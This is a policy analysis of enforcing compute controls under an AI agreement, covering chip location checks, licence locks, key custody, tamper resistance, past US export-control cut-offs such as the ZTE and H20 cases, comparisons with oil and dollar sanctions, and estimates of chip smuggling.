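A licensing authority may also want to know whether a chip is still in the country that bought it. In one method, a server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

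Several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security features that could support such a system. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the main vulnerability is the chip's secret key. Anyone who extracted it could answer the servers from another device and give a false location.

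These checks would help to catch smuggling, but they don't show what a chip is doing. A recipient could pass every check while training a forbidden model in a declared data centre. If a check reveals that a chip is missing, the authority still can't cut off access to it unless the chip also has a lock. The two methods work better together, because the authority could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that failed to prove its location.

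Inspectors can do much of this without new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately, but the recipient would have to keep letting the inspectors in.

### The dispute over backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, in its H20 chip. The H20 was a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China under American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

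Nvidia denied the allegation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that such functions would help hackers and hostile states and would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software that customers control, such as tools for monitoring their own systems.

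A recipient that agreed to a licence lock by treaty would know about the lock before buying the chips and could examine the design. This answers the part of the Chinese complaint that concerns secrecy. Reber's security objection still applies, because the chips would contain a function that can disable them.

Offline licensing has no stop command for a hacker to send, but it can still be attacked. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue false licences and keep a violator's chips running. An attacker who disabled the licensing office for long enough would stop every chip that needed a renewal, including those of states that had kept to the agreement. Longer allowances would give the office more time to recover, but they would also let a violator's chips run for longer.

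Buyers would have other reasons for caution. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the most detailed design for a built-in lock, requires about 10 kilobytes of data to leave the data centre for each renewal. A government that keeps a military or intelligence facility disconnected from outside networks might fear that the message carried secrets. Petrie also acknowledges that outsiders could trust the lock only after closely investigating its design, its manufacture and how the keys were put into the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose publishing the design of the security hardware so that anyone can inspect it. This would help, but a buyer would still have to confirm that the chips it received matched the published design.

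### Who would hold the keys

Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run. If the United States held it alone, the recipient would depend on American goodwill to keep using the chips it already owned as well as to get new ones. A snapback clause would formally restrict the supplier, but the key would give the supplier more power than an export control does.

Under multiparty control, several governments would hold separate keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes licences that need a signature from any one government in a group, from a majority, or from all of them. If one signature is enough, a single friendly government can keep a violator's chips running. If every government must sign, any of them can stop the chips by refusing, much as one permanent member of the Security Council could restore the sanctions on Iran. A majority rule prevents any single government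 from cutting off the recipient or shielding it from the penalty.

Multiparty control could also apply to individual projects. Chips would not start a large training run until the required governments had signed an approval. The governments would need details about the run to judge it, and the developer might regard some of them as trade or state secrets.

Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative, the lowest of his four levels of readiness. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one does not respond. If a government with a veto fails to reply, perhaps because of an election or a war, the recipient's chips will stop even though nobody has accused the recipient of anything.

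### What is ready and what needs new chips

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty were the least developed. The most developed ones rely on inspections, company records or legal controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, give estimates for some of the others.

| Mechanism | Can it cover chips already in use? | Estimated readiness | Source |
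|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Yes, with access to the site | Now | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location checks by software | Yes, on chips with suitable security features | Near term, with no new research | Ansari |
| Offline licensing through firmware | Yes, through an update | Within a year, with low resistance to tampering | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Add-on security processor | Yes, after retrofitting | Under two years to design and test, plus installation | Scher and Thiergart |
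| Controls built into new chips | No | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely | Ansari, citing an earlier estimate |
| Multiparty control | No | No working design | Ansari |

The quickest way to add a licence lock is through firmware, the basic software that runs inside a chip, but it is also the weakest. Ansari points out that the H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and the chip's firmware gives access to them. A firmware lock might be enough for a company that risks prosecution at home, but a government with skilled engineers and the chips in its own buildings would be much harder to stop.

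Stronger designs need extra hardware. Petrie would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for defences against skilled attackers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* instead describes a separate processor that supervises the AI chip, with both sealed in an enclosure that detects tampering. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but a single failure would defeat it. Nobody has published how much the supervision would slow the chip.

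Scher and Thiergart consider one version of this supervising processor especially promising because it could be added to existing chips. In November 2024 they estimated that it would take under two years, but in April 2026 Ansari still placed the approach among those without a working prototype. Even if the device were finished, installers would need access to every chip, including those in the recipient's most sensitive facilities. The recipient would have to agree to this before any breach, since it would be unlikely to let them in afterwards.

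Building the lock into new chips avoids the installation problem but leaves the old chips uncontrolled. If sales of computing power kept growing about 2.5 times a year and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked chips' share of all the computing power ever sold worldwide would fall to 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. The share would be much larger for a recipient that bought heavily before the change.

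The development and deployment estimates that Ansari cites add up to between five and a half and eight years. In that time, new manufacturers could weaken the supplier states' ability to insist on locked chips. Under an agreement signed today, the supplier could realistically withdraw cloud services, model access and future shipments, but not the chips it had already delivered.

### The limits of tamper resistance

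Every lock of this kind has to work on a device its opponent owns, so Ansari distinguishes between types of opponent. Ordinary companies would mostly look for software weaknesses, many of which existing protections can deal with. Well-funded criminal groups could also attack some of the hardware. States have specialised laboratories and could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip. The security features on today's AI chips offer little help against such attacks, because they were designed to protect cloud customers from one another.

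The lock is hard to defeat by tampering with individual chips because a large training run needs so many of them. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and a training run on the scale of Grok 4's needs tens of thousands. He is more worried that a state could plant a weakness during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run. An accidental flaw shared by every chip would be just as useful to a violator, which would have to find it only once.

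Ansari concludes that locks need not be unbreakable. Against states, he would settle for hardware that shows signs of tampering, just as the IAEA's seals show whether someone has opened a container. Inspectors could then discover an attack on the chips and report it as a breach.

This standard fits the case of a state that wants to cheat in secret and stay in the agreement. It is much less useful after a snapback, because a state that has already lost its licences and expelled the inspectors no longer needs to hide what it does to its chips. The lock can then only delay the state, and the delay has to last longer than the forbidden project.

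## What happened when chip access was cut off and restored in the past?

No AI agreement has contained a chip-access snapback clause, so such clauses are untested. The nearest evidence comes from American export controls on China between 2018 and 2026. Several times, the United States cut off supplies to a Chinese company or the whole country, then relented within months. The 2018 ban on ZTE is the closest match because the company had agreed to the penalty before it broke the rules.

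### The ZTE ban of 2018

ZTE, which makes phones and telephone network equipment, relied heavily on American chips and software in 2018. In March 2017 it had settled a case over illegal sales of American equipment to Iran and shipments to North Korea. It admitted 380 violations, including 96 for obstructing the investigation, and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion.

The settlement also included penalties that would apply only if ZTE broke the terms of a seven-year probation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, the Bureau (BIS) suspended both $300 million of the fine and a denial order, which bars a company from any dealings in goods, software or technology subject to US export rules. If ZTE violated its probation, BIS could activate the denial order for up to seven years.

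One of those terms required ZTE to give BIS truthful information. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE claimed it had disciplined, or would soon discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. On 2 February 2018, BIS asked for details. ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

On 6 March, ZTE's lawyers admitted by telephone to the false statements. BIS gave formal notice on 13 March that it proposed to activate the ban, and ZTE replied three days later. On 15 April, BIS imposed the ban in full, effective immediately, until 13 March 2025. This was 72 days after BIS's first question and 33 days after its formal notice. The process was quick partly because ZTE had confessed and BIS could decide the case alone.

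In its defence, ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid reprimanding staff and cutting their bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken illogical risks throughout the investigation. The case suggests that even a severe penalty may not deter violations, since ZTE believed the ban would destroy it and still gave false answers about a problem it could easily have fixed. In a large organisation, the people who break a rule may never have weighed the penalty. The same could happen in a state where a ministry or laboratory starts a forbidden project without telling the officials who negotiate chip imports.

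BIS also considered collecting only the suspended $300 million. It reasoned that paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, so a further fine of about a third of that amount was unlikely to reform the company.

The ban covered repairs and maintenance as well as new supplies. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased, although it still had enough cash (*Inside Information Announcement*, 2018). The company stopped most of its business until July and lost 7.8 billion yuan in the first half of the year, its worst half-year result, according to Reuters' *China's ZTE Corp lost $1 billion in 2018, despite last quarter rebound*.

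In 2018, ZTE's revenue fell 21.4 percent to 85.5 billion yuan, and the company went from a profit of 4.57 billion yuan the year before to a net loss of 6.98 billion yuan (about $1 billion), according to *Despite a $1 billion loss ZTE is seeing light*, a Telecoms.com article. ZTE attributed the loss to a new $1 billion penalty and to the interruption of its business. The penalty alone would account for more than half of the swing from profit to loss.

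ZTE suffered quickly because it needed a steady supply of components to make its products. A state that already had working AI data centres would feel a cut-off more slowly.

### How ZTE got its supplies back

When it announced the ban on ZTE, the US Department of Commerce (2018) called it a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions". Within a month, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, and complained that too many Chinese jobs had been lost. The next day he linked the matter to the trade deal the two governments were negotiating.

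On 8 June BIS approved a new settlement. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and place another $400 million in an American bank account as security for its future conduct. It also had to replace its board and pay for compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had met the financial conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018). The ban, which was meant to last almost seven years, had been in force for 89 days.

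The new settlement put ZTE on probation for ten years and included another suspended ban. If ZTE committed a breach, BIS could activate the ban for ten years from the breach. The United States also gained money and closer supervision of ZTE. The 2017 settlement had not specified how ZTE could end an active ban, so the terms for ending it were open to negotiation. By the third quarter ZTE was making a profit again.

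The length of a ban matters for AI agreements. If a state with enough chips already installed began a forbidden ninety-day training run on the day it lost access to new chips, a cut-off as short as ZTE's would end the day before the run finished.

### Letters that bind one company

The denial order on ZTE required a formal notice and a chance to respond. BIS has a faster tool for American sellers. Under several provisions of the US export regulations, it can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to sell a particular product to a particular country or type of customer. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter.

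BIS has to identify a risk covered by the regulations, such as the use of a product by a foreign military or in a Chinese supercomputer. It does not have to publish the letter or consult the industry. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company receives notice. The notice can be oral if BIS confirms it in writing within two working days.

A letter does not formally prohibit sales, since the company can still apply for a licence. But BIS can stop the trade by refusing applications or leaving them unanswered, and can reopen it just as easily by granting licences or withdrawing the letter.

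A snapback clause would benefit from the speed of these letters but not from their secrecy. The state that lost its chip supply could not read the legal terms of the cutoff, and other members of the agreement could not check whether the supplier had carried out the penalty. Each letter also binds only the company that receives it, so BIS would have to write to every firm that sold a comparable chip.

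### Nvidia's H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. The H20 complied with the existing controls, and the US government had not accused Nvidia's customers of breaking any agreement.

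Nvidia had large stocks of H20 chips that it could no longer sell to the customers they were made for. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended that month, and could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its rival AMD, whose MI308 chip faced the same requirement, warned of charges of up to $800 million.

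An American company bore much of the immediate cost of the sudden cutoff, which gave it a strong reason to lobby for a reversal. A snapback clause would create the same pressure for a reversal each time the supplier state used it, especially if the recipient had become a large customer.

On 14 July, 96 days after the first notice, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Officials had justified the restriction on security grounds, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to grant licences was part of a deal with China on rare-earth magnets. BIS began issuing the licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

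When Nvidia was allowed to sell the H20 in China again, its customers did not return. After the dispute over alleged backdoors in the chip, the Chinese government told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from a peak of 95 percent to practically nothing. A second cut-off of the H20 would have had little effect, because China had largely stopped buying it. Each use of the penalty may lead the recipient to depend less on the supplier, which would weaken the next use.

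### The ban on chip-design software

Engineers design modern chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which arranges billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market along with Germany's Siemens, whose EDA business is also based in the United States. BIS told the three companies, in letters beginning on 23 May 2025, that they needed licences to supply this software to China.

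The two governments had agreed to a trade truce in Geneva earlier that month. American officials then complained that China was delaying licences for rare-earth exports, and President Trump accused China of violating the agreement. The software ban was closer to a snapback than the H20 restriction was, because the United States believed that China had broken a deal and withdrew technology in response.

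Synopsys stopped sales and new orders in China and suspended its financial forecasts. In the previous financial year, China had accounted for roughly 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and about 12 percent of Cadence's. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, after further negotiations led to an understanding on rare earths. The ban had lasted 40 days, which was too short to show how losing the software would have affected Chinese designers, because an advanced chip usually takes more than a year to design.

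Both governments could claim success. China agreed to release more rare earths, which suggests that the ban put pressure on it. But the United States gave up its ban to obtain materials that it had been able to buy freely only a few months earlier. The episode is decent evidence that a technology cut-off can bring a recipient back to negotiations, but much weaker evidence that the supplier can keep the cut-off in place until the recipient fully complies, once the recipient has found something to withhold in return.

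### Rare earths as counter-pressure

Rare earths are 17 metals. Manufacturers use some of them in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. According to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent. Its share of permanent-magnet production was even higher.

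China can withhold refined metals much as the states that supply AI chips can withhold chips. Other countries have ore, but few can refine it in quantity, and China's rivals would need years to build their own plants. A government that cuts off China's supply of chips therefore risks losing materials that its own car makers and weapons manufacturers need.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In October it extended the controls to foreign manufacturers. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* describes a rule under which a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare-earth material made up more than 0.1 percent of it. The rule also covered products made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing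 the metals. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign-made chips through its foreign-produced direct product rule.

President Trump responded by threatening a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a complete ban on critical software. He carried out neither threat. Later that month he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a one-year truce.

China kept its leverage under the truce. It left the April licensing system in force and suspended only the October additions. It also suspended a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which have civilian and military uses, to the United States. Newsmax's *China Suspends Ban on Exports of Gallium, Germanium, Antimony to US* (2025) gives 27 November 2026 as the end date of that suspension.

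### A suspension with an expiry date

In return, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Before the rule, a listed company could sometimes buy restricted goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for 42 days before the suspension began on 10 November.

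The suspension notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), removed the Affiliates Rule from the export regulations on 10 November 2025 and set it to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS intervened. *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, described the licence requirements as due to "snap back into place".

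This is the closest an American chip restriction has come to an automatic snapback, but it depended on a date. The restrictions were due to return on 10 November even if China complied fully, and a broken promise in January would not have triggered anything new before then. The United States could also cancel the return at any time by publishing a short notice, whereas other governments had no way to block the Iran snapback.

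The rule was worded to return "absent a future extension", which Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* took as a sign that it might remain a bargaining tool in trade talks.

### What happened in November 2026

The restrictions did not return. Trump and Xi agreed in September to extend the truce until 10 January 2027, but BIS published its extension only on 9 November, one day before the Affiliates Rule was due to come back, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS could wait that long because export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirements for public notice and a delayed start.

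China extended its own suspension of new rare earth controls the same day and to the same date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It also postponed a 24 percent tariff on American goods for two months but kept a 10 percent one.

The two governments renewed the arrangement while accusing each other of bad conduct. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told his Chinese counterpart in early November that China had to implement its Busan commitments fully and immediately. A month earlier, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had complained that China was supplying rare earths more slowly and in smaller quantities than it had promised. According to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*, China also expressed serious concerns about new American restrictions.

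The United States could have punished China for falling short by letting the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire, but it extended the suspension. Part of the reason may be that China was still sending some rare earths, and restoring the rule could have led it to send none. An all-or-nothing penalty is hard to use against a partial breach, particularly when the other side is still providing something valuable.

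The extension kept the rule's automatic return but moved it to January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extra two months and could still reinstate the rule without further notice. Companies therefore had to keep preparing for restrictions that might never come. A short suspension keeps companies aware of the threat, but it would be a poor basis for building a data centre, which needs chips and support for years.

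### A new restriction during the truce

On 16 November, one week after the extension, BIS issued a different rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries, which took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Data centres that already serve such customers have ninety days to obtain licences or face restrictions on future supplies.

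ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips provide a fifth of China's AI computing power. In clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, it estimates their share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If these figures are right, the United States could cut off a large part of China's computing power without disabling any chips in China.

The rule also affects third countries. Most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence because BIS considers diversion more likely there, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. A country's access to chips therefore depends partly on how well its government polices them.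 But BIS alone decides what counts as tolerating evasion, and it has not promised any country that good conduct will preserve its access.

*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule. But on 24 November, after Trump and Xi met again, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony restrictions to 27 January. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* adds that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the American announcement. So the United States could tighten its controls during the truce without immediately losing access to those minerals.

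Enforcement is less certain. Before the rule appeared, Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that the department will fully enforce the new rule, because Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during the scandal.

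The truce expires on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before the ninety-day period for existing data centres ends. This gives China another chance to bargain over the rule, in talks on renewing the truce, before the United States has had to refuse many licences.

### Quick to impose, hard to keep

The table compares the five controls. For the H20, the time in force ends when new licences were promised, although BIS didn't issue them until some weeks later.

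| Control | Trigger | Formal notice before it took effect | Time in force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on supplies to ZTE, 2018 | False statements during probation | 33 days | 89 days | New settlement, with $1 billion paid and $400 million held as security |
| H20 licence requirement, 2025 | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | None | 96 days | Promise of licences, linked to a rare-earths deal |
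| Chip-design software letters, 2025 | Dispute over rare-earth supplies | None | 40 days | Rare-earths deal |
| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | Purchases through unlisted subsidiaries | None | 42 days | Mutual suspension, since extended |
| Rule on rented computing power, 2026 | Chinese use of chips in other countries | 3 days, with 90 days for existing providers | In force at the end of November 2026 | Not ended |

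The United States never took more than five weeks after formal notice to impose a control, and usually imposed it immediately. It abandoned or suspended the first four controls within a hundred days. It relented because its president wanted a trade deal and, in 2025, because China could stop exporting materials that American industry needed, not because of legal or administrative obstacles.

These cases make export controls look less durable than they are, because they are the ones in which the United States changed its mind. A government can keep a control for years if it considers the matter too important to bargain away. US restrictions on Huawei have survived years of trade talks, and in November 2025, as the truce began, Trump still refused to let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips, then its most advanced.

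But a recipient cannot easily tell beforehand which controls belong in that category. American officials defended the H20 restriction on national security grounds, then lifted it as part of a trade deal, and the United States later approved sales of the more powerful H200. A state considering a breach could reasonably expect to negotiate an end to the cutoff within months. Even if that expectation were wrong, it would weaken the threat.

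Most countries that import AI chips could not retaliate against the United States as China did, so they would find it harder to get a penalty lifted. A snapback clause would probably be most credible against states with little leverage, although China has far more capacity than most of them to train a dangerous model.

### Would a treaty breach be different?

A defender of snapback clauses could reply that most of these were trade disputes. The United States used export controls to gain concessions on tariffs, soybeans and minerals, so it gave them up when it received enough in return. China had signed no agreement limiting its AI models. If a country signed one and an international body found it in breach, a U.S. president who restored its chips would have to explain why he was rewarding a dangerous project.

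This argument has some merit. Several supplier states would be party to the agreement, and they could agree that none of them would resume sales alone. China could also lose sympathy if it restricted minerals to protect a forbidden training run, whereas in 2025 it was able to present its restrictions as a reply to American tariffs and export controls.

ZTE is the hardest case for this reply. The company had signed an agreement with a specified penalty, it admitted the breach, and the responsible agency imposed the penalty in full. The ban still became part of a trade negotiation within a month. ZTE had lied about staff bonuses, which did not threaten anyone's safety, so the United States had less reason to hold firm than it would after a dangerous training run. But a state could retaliate in more ways than ZTE could. If it stopped selling magnets to American factories, an official finding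 of breach would not replace them, and the United States would have to decide how long it could manage without them.

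## Is it easier to enforce than oil or financial sanctions?

In theory, AI chips are easy to withhold. A handful of firms make them, so few governments have to agree to withhold them, and the recipient has no equally good substitute. Developers used Chinese chips for only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from CNAS, an American security think tank.

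Chips are also easier to track than oil because officials can count them and identify each one by its serial number. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that each sale require a licence identifying the chips, their recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers also need to keep buying new chips, because each generation is much faster than the last. Nvidia's B200, for example, has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100.

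Oil sanctions on Iran try to stop the country from selling, so they need the cooperation of its customers' governments. A chip cut-off stops a country from buying, so the governments that have to cooperate are those of its suppliers.

| Criterion | Iranian oil | Dollar payments | AI chips | Easiest to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Every large buyer, above all China | United States, with banks elsewhere following | United States for most finished chips, but many countries to stop resale | Finance |
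| Ease of substitution | Other buyers, at a discount | Other currencies and small banks, at a higher cost | Weaker domestic chips, or rented ones | Chips |
| Ease of hiding the trade | Visible tankers, but cargoes of disguised origin | Banks record each payment | Small, valuable goods that are hard to trace after sale | Finance |
| Speed of effect | Weeks to months | Days | Immediate for new sales, none for installed chips | Finance |
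| Cost to the state imposing it | Higher world oil prices | Small at first, with a gradual move away from the dollar | Lost exports and possible retaliation | Finance |
| Harm to bystanders | Fuel buyers everywhere and the target's population | The target's population, including patients | Ordinary chip users and data centres in third countries | Chips, probably |

### Iran's oil exports

The American sanctions of 2012 worked mainly through banks. A foreign bank that handled oil payments for Iran's central bank could lose access to the American financial system unless its country had significantly cut its purchases of Iranian oil. From July 2012, the European Union also banned imports of Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half.

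The 2015 nuclear deal lifted these sanctions, and exports recovered. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. It exempted eight buyers at first, then ended the exemptions in May 2019, and exports collapsed again.

This time Iran rebuilt its oil trade without a deal. It stabilised exports at roughly 1.5 million barrels a day, mostly through covert channels, according to *Sanctions without shock?* (2026), an analysis by the Dutch institute Clingendael. The table's figures since 2025 come from the tanker-tracking firms Kpler and Vortexa, as reported by RTÉ, bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s oil sales soar past pre-war levels*, Gulf News' *Tightened sanctions and shipping curbs slash Tehran’s crude flows to six-year low* and Kpler's *Iran’s blockade trilemma*. The earlier figures are approximate.

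| Period | Situation | Exports, barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Before the main oil sanctions | About 2.5 million |
| 2013 | After the American and European measures of 2012 | A little over 1 million |
| Spring 2018 | Sanctions lifted under the nuclear deal | About 2.5 million |
| 2019–2020, at the lowest | American sanctions restored | Below 0.5 million |
| 2025, average | Covert trade well established | 1.68 million |
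| Early February 2026 | Four months after UN sanctions returned | About 2 million |
| May 2026 | American naval blockade | 0.21 to 0.26 million |
| August 2026 | Blockade reimposed | About 0.25 million (loadings) |

Tankers carrying Iranian oil evade sanctions by switching off the transponders that broadcast their position and pumping the oil onto other ships at sea, often off Malaysia. Traders can then sell the oil as Malaysian. The main customers are independent Chinese refineries, which have little American business to lose. The Stimson Center reports that China has taken more than 1.5 million barrels a day at large discounts, so the sanctions have cost Iran money even when they have not stopped the oil.

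UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under the original snapback clause, but they made little visible difference. The buyers most afraid of sanctions had already stopped buying because of American sanctions, and China and Russia disputed that the UN measures had legally returned. A clause can restore a restriction automatically, but the target's main trading partner may still ignore it.

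Iran's oil exports collapsed only when the United States used force. The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April 2026, during its war with Iran. An analyst quoted by The Nation Thailand attributed the fall in exports to the blockade, disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and the reluctance of shipowners and insurers to enter the area. The United States reimposed the blockade on 13 July after a deal to halt the war broke down (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*). MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran's Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* found no visible sign of a tanker loading between 17 September and early November, although some may have loaded unseen.

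A navy can watch a few oil terminals, but it could do much less to stop servers arriving in China by air freight or lorry. The blockade is therefore a poor guide to how well anyone could enforce a chip cut-off.

### How one state can cut another off from the dollar

Most international payments in dollars pass through the United States, even when neither party is American. Suppose an Iranian importer wants to pay a South Korean manufacturer. Each side's bank needs a correspondent bank, usually in New York, that holds a dollar account for it. The importer's correspondent transfers the money to the manufacturer's correspondent through a clearing system such as CHIPS or Fedwire. Both correspondents have to obey American law, so they refuse the payment if the law forbids it.

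The United States extends this power by threatening foreign banks with the loss of their own correspondent accounts. Without these accounts, a bank would lose much of its international business. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Most banks would rather drop a customer than risk such a penalty, so they do much of the enforcement themselves.

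SWIFT, a separate system, is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions among more than 11,000 financial institutions but does not move the money. A bank without SWIFT can still send instructions by other means, but these are slower and produce more errors, and many partners will not use them. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012, under EU law. In 2018 the EU opposed the restored American sanctions, but SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks that November, after American officials warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions.

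The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny its opponents access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

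Dollar clearing lets the United States both see payments and block them. The chip industry also has obvious chokepoints, but it gives supplier states much less visibility, because a buyer needs the supplier only for the purchase. A bank needs its correspondent bank again for the next payment, whereas a chip works for years without any contact with Nvidia or TSMC. Once the chip leaves the first buyer's warehouse, the supplier state may not know where it is. Cloud computing is closer to finance, since the provider handles every job and can refuse the next one.

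Cutting a country off from the dollar also has limits. Chinese buyers can pay for Iranian oil in goods, or in yuan through small banks that do no business in the United States. But the restrictions still matter. In *Why Iran's oil production will rebound faster than its neighbours*, Kpler expects the effect of Iran's return to the oil market to depend on how far the United States waives its sanctions, particularly those on financial transactions.

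### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

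Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, reaching about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, reaching about 700,000.

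Both calculations depend heavily on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the chips on its list. One involves Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under investigation, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but their absence from the inventory doesn't prove that they did.

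Other estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap. CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case.

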